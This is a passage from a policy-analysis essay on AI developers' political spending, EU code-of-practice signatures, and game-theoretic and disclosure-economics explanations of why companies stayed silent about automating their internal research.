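According to their federal lobbying filings, Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta's total is still little more than an hour of its revenue. It also includes lobbying on subjects such as privacy and children's online safety, because companies don't break down their spending by issue. The filings list the bills each company lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each or, usually, which side it took.

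Election money is easier to interpret, because a political committee supports some candidates and opposes others. Several of the largest committees are super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

- In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that began with commitments of more than $100 million. It wanted national rules in place of a patchwork of state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.
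- In September 2025 Meta started a super PAC for state elections, the American Technology Excellence Project, and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars.
- In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, supports controls on chip exports and opposes preemption without strong federal rules.

In its March submission, Meta seems only to have complained about fragmented state rules, but within six months it was paying to influence who would write them. Brockman spent his own money, so his spending is weaker evidence about OpenAI's incentives, and OpenAI has since supported New York's law. Still, a company's president rarely spends heavily on a cause he expects to hurt the company.

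Anthropic's $20 million gift was more than six times its lobbying budget for the previous year, and the recipient supported roughly what Anthropic had asked for in 2025. This rules out the possibility that Anthropic raised those subjects only for show. It doesn't show whether Anthropic believed in the rules or wanted to burden rivals, because a company with either motive might pay that much for rules it already follows. But the gift is hard to explain as tailoring to the White House, since it supported opponents of the preemption that the White House was by then demanding.

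### Who signed the EU code of practice

The EU offered a better test in July 2025, when it published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Independent experts wrote the code to help companies comply with the AI Act, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to every provider. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains that companies that sign gain legal certainty that the others lack.

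The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories of the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

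*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies that signed the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Under the Act, fines on providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be about $5 billion on its 2024 revenue. Meta still refused to sign, so it evidently thought the code's demands were a real problem for its business. That is not surprising, because Meta releases model weights and cannot monitor the copies that other people run.

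The other companies' signatures are evidence against a simple version of the tailoring explanation. The Trump administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and five of the six signed anyway. Google's signature is the most surprising, since in March it had asked Washington to oppose the kind of broad disclosure requirements that the EU was considering. When it announced it would sign, it repeated its worry about exposing trade secrets. But signing was also the easier course for a company staying in the European market, so these signatures do not prove that the companies cared about safety.

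None of these acts is evidence of the companies' incentives on internal research automation, because no company spent money for or against a rule on reporting it. The only evidence on that subject is the companies' silence, which needs a different kind of analysis.

### Two companies and a report

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to report how much of their research their models do. The payoffs are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars. If neither reports, each gets 4. A company that files a report lowers its own payoff by 2, because the report reveals something about its methods and attracts officials' questions. The report raises the other company's payoff by 3, because that company learns from it and benefits if better-informed officials prevent an accident that would discredit the whole industry. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

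| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| A stays silent | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

If company B reports, company A gets 5 by reporting and 7 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A gets 2 by reporting and 4 by staying silent. A is better off silent whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so they end with 4 each, although they would get 5 each if both reported. Neither can bring that about alone, and a promise to report would not help much, because each would gain by breaking it.

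A fine for not reporting can change this. With a fine of 3, a company that stays silent while the other reports gets 4 instead of 7, which is less than the 5 it would get by reporting. If both stay silent, each gets 1, and either could get 2 by reporting. So both companies report, both end up better off than without the fine, and neither pays it. A company might therefore refuse to report voluntarily and still sincerely accept a law that requires everyone to report.

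The result depends on the companies being alike. If A is far ahead in automating its research, it has little to learn from B, and B's report might be worth only 1 to it. Under the rule A would get 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, less than the 4 it gets when neither reports, so A would oppose the rule and B would support it. Each company can only guess at its rival's methods, and if both believe they are ahead, both will oppose a rule that would have helped them.

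Confidential reports to an official would reduce the filer's loss, but they would also reduce the benefit, since the rival would no longer learn anything directly. Suppose the loss falls from 2 to 0.5 and the report's value to the other company falls from 3 to 1. Under the rule each company then gets 4.5, a smaller gain than before. But a leader could accept the rule more easily, because A would gain if B's report were worth more than 0.5 to it.

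### When silence should count as bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that a sceptical audience will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. This well-known result in economics suggests that companies shouldn't be able to stay silent for long.

Imagine five developers whose internal use of AI carries risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Officials know that these are the five values but not which developer has which. Each developer wants to look as safe as possible and can prove its own value if it chooses to. The reasoning then runs like this:

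1. If all five are silent, officials assume the average, 3. The developers at 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they report.
2. The silent ones are now 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 4. The developer at 3 reports.
3. The average of the last two is 4.5, so the developer at 4 reports.
4. Only the developer at 5 is still silent, and everybody knows why.

Voluntary disclosure would reveal everything, and a law would add nothing, only if several conditions held, and most of them did not. If they had, the six companies' silence in March 2025 would be damning.

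This argument holds only if reporting does a company no harm. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that when reporting does cause harm, companies with middling news also keep quiet. If the harm is 1.2 in the example, the developers at 1 and 2 still report, but the developer at 3 would gain only 1 and stays silent with the others. Officials then can't tell a 3 from a 5. The loss of trade secrets that Google feared is this kind of harm.

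The audience also has to know that the company has the information. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that when the audience is unsure of this, a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with nothing to report. No agreed measure of research automation existed in March 2025, so a developer could plausibly say that it had never measured its own. The company must also be able to prove what it reports, and outsiders still could not check such figures in 2026.

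Somebody then has to notice that a company has left something out, and respond to it. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of information that others withheld (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). The White House had not asked about internal use and had just revoked a reporting duty, so it was unlikely to penalise a company for not mentioning internal use.

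Finally, everyone has to agree on which news is bad. An official worried about runaway AI progress would be alarmed to hear that models did most of a developer's research, while an investor would be delighted. If the developer published no figure, the official might suspect a high one and the investor a low one. This helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI published such figures in 2026, when the figures were impressive, and announced them as achievements.

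Anthropic's silence, at least, was probably not a sign of bad news. Anthropic says Claude had written very little of the company's merged code up to early 2025, so the company had little to hide or boast about on that measure.

### Why nobody asked for a common rule

The companies might not propose a rule that binds all of them, even if it would leave them all better off, because only the company that asks loses goodwill, while every company shares the benefit. Suppose that the rule is worth 1 to each company, as in the example, and that a request raises the chance of getting it by 5 percentage points. The expected gain to each company is 0.05. If a company would lose 0.2 in goodwill at the White House by asking, each one will say nothing and hope that a rival asks.

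To justify risking that much goodwill, the request would have to raise the chance of the rule above 20 per cent. No company could have believed in March 2025 that its request would do so. If the six companies had asked together, their chances would have been better and each would have risked less goodwill. The Frontier Model Forum was the obvious body to organise a joint request, but it did not work on research automation.

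The companies may also have doubted that the rule would benefit them. It would not bind DeepSeek, so any reports that became public would help a competitor that gave nothing in return. Companies might also have expected officials to add questions every year until the burden of reporting outweighed the benefit. In the example, the gain disappears when the burden of a report rises from 2 to 3. A developer that expected to pull ahead by automating its research had the most to lose, and any of the leading three could have expected this.

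The silence can therefore be explained without pure secrecy, the last of the five explanations. Six companies that cared moderately about secrets, faced a sceptical reader and couldn't act together would also have stayed silent. But secrecy may still have mattered, because a company determined to hide its research methods would have sent the same submission.

OpenAI's incentives had changed by June 2026, when it proposed that outside assessors examine highly capable internal deployments at every leading developer. California already required large developers to report on the risks of internal use, so OpenAI could no longer avoid part of the burden. A federal rule that replaced state laws would also have given OpenAI relief from those laws in return for the reports.
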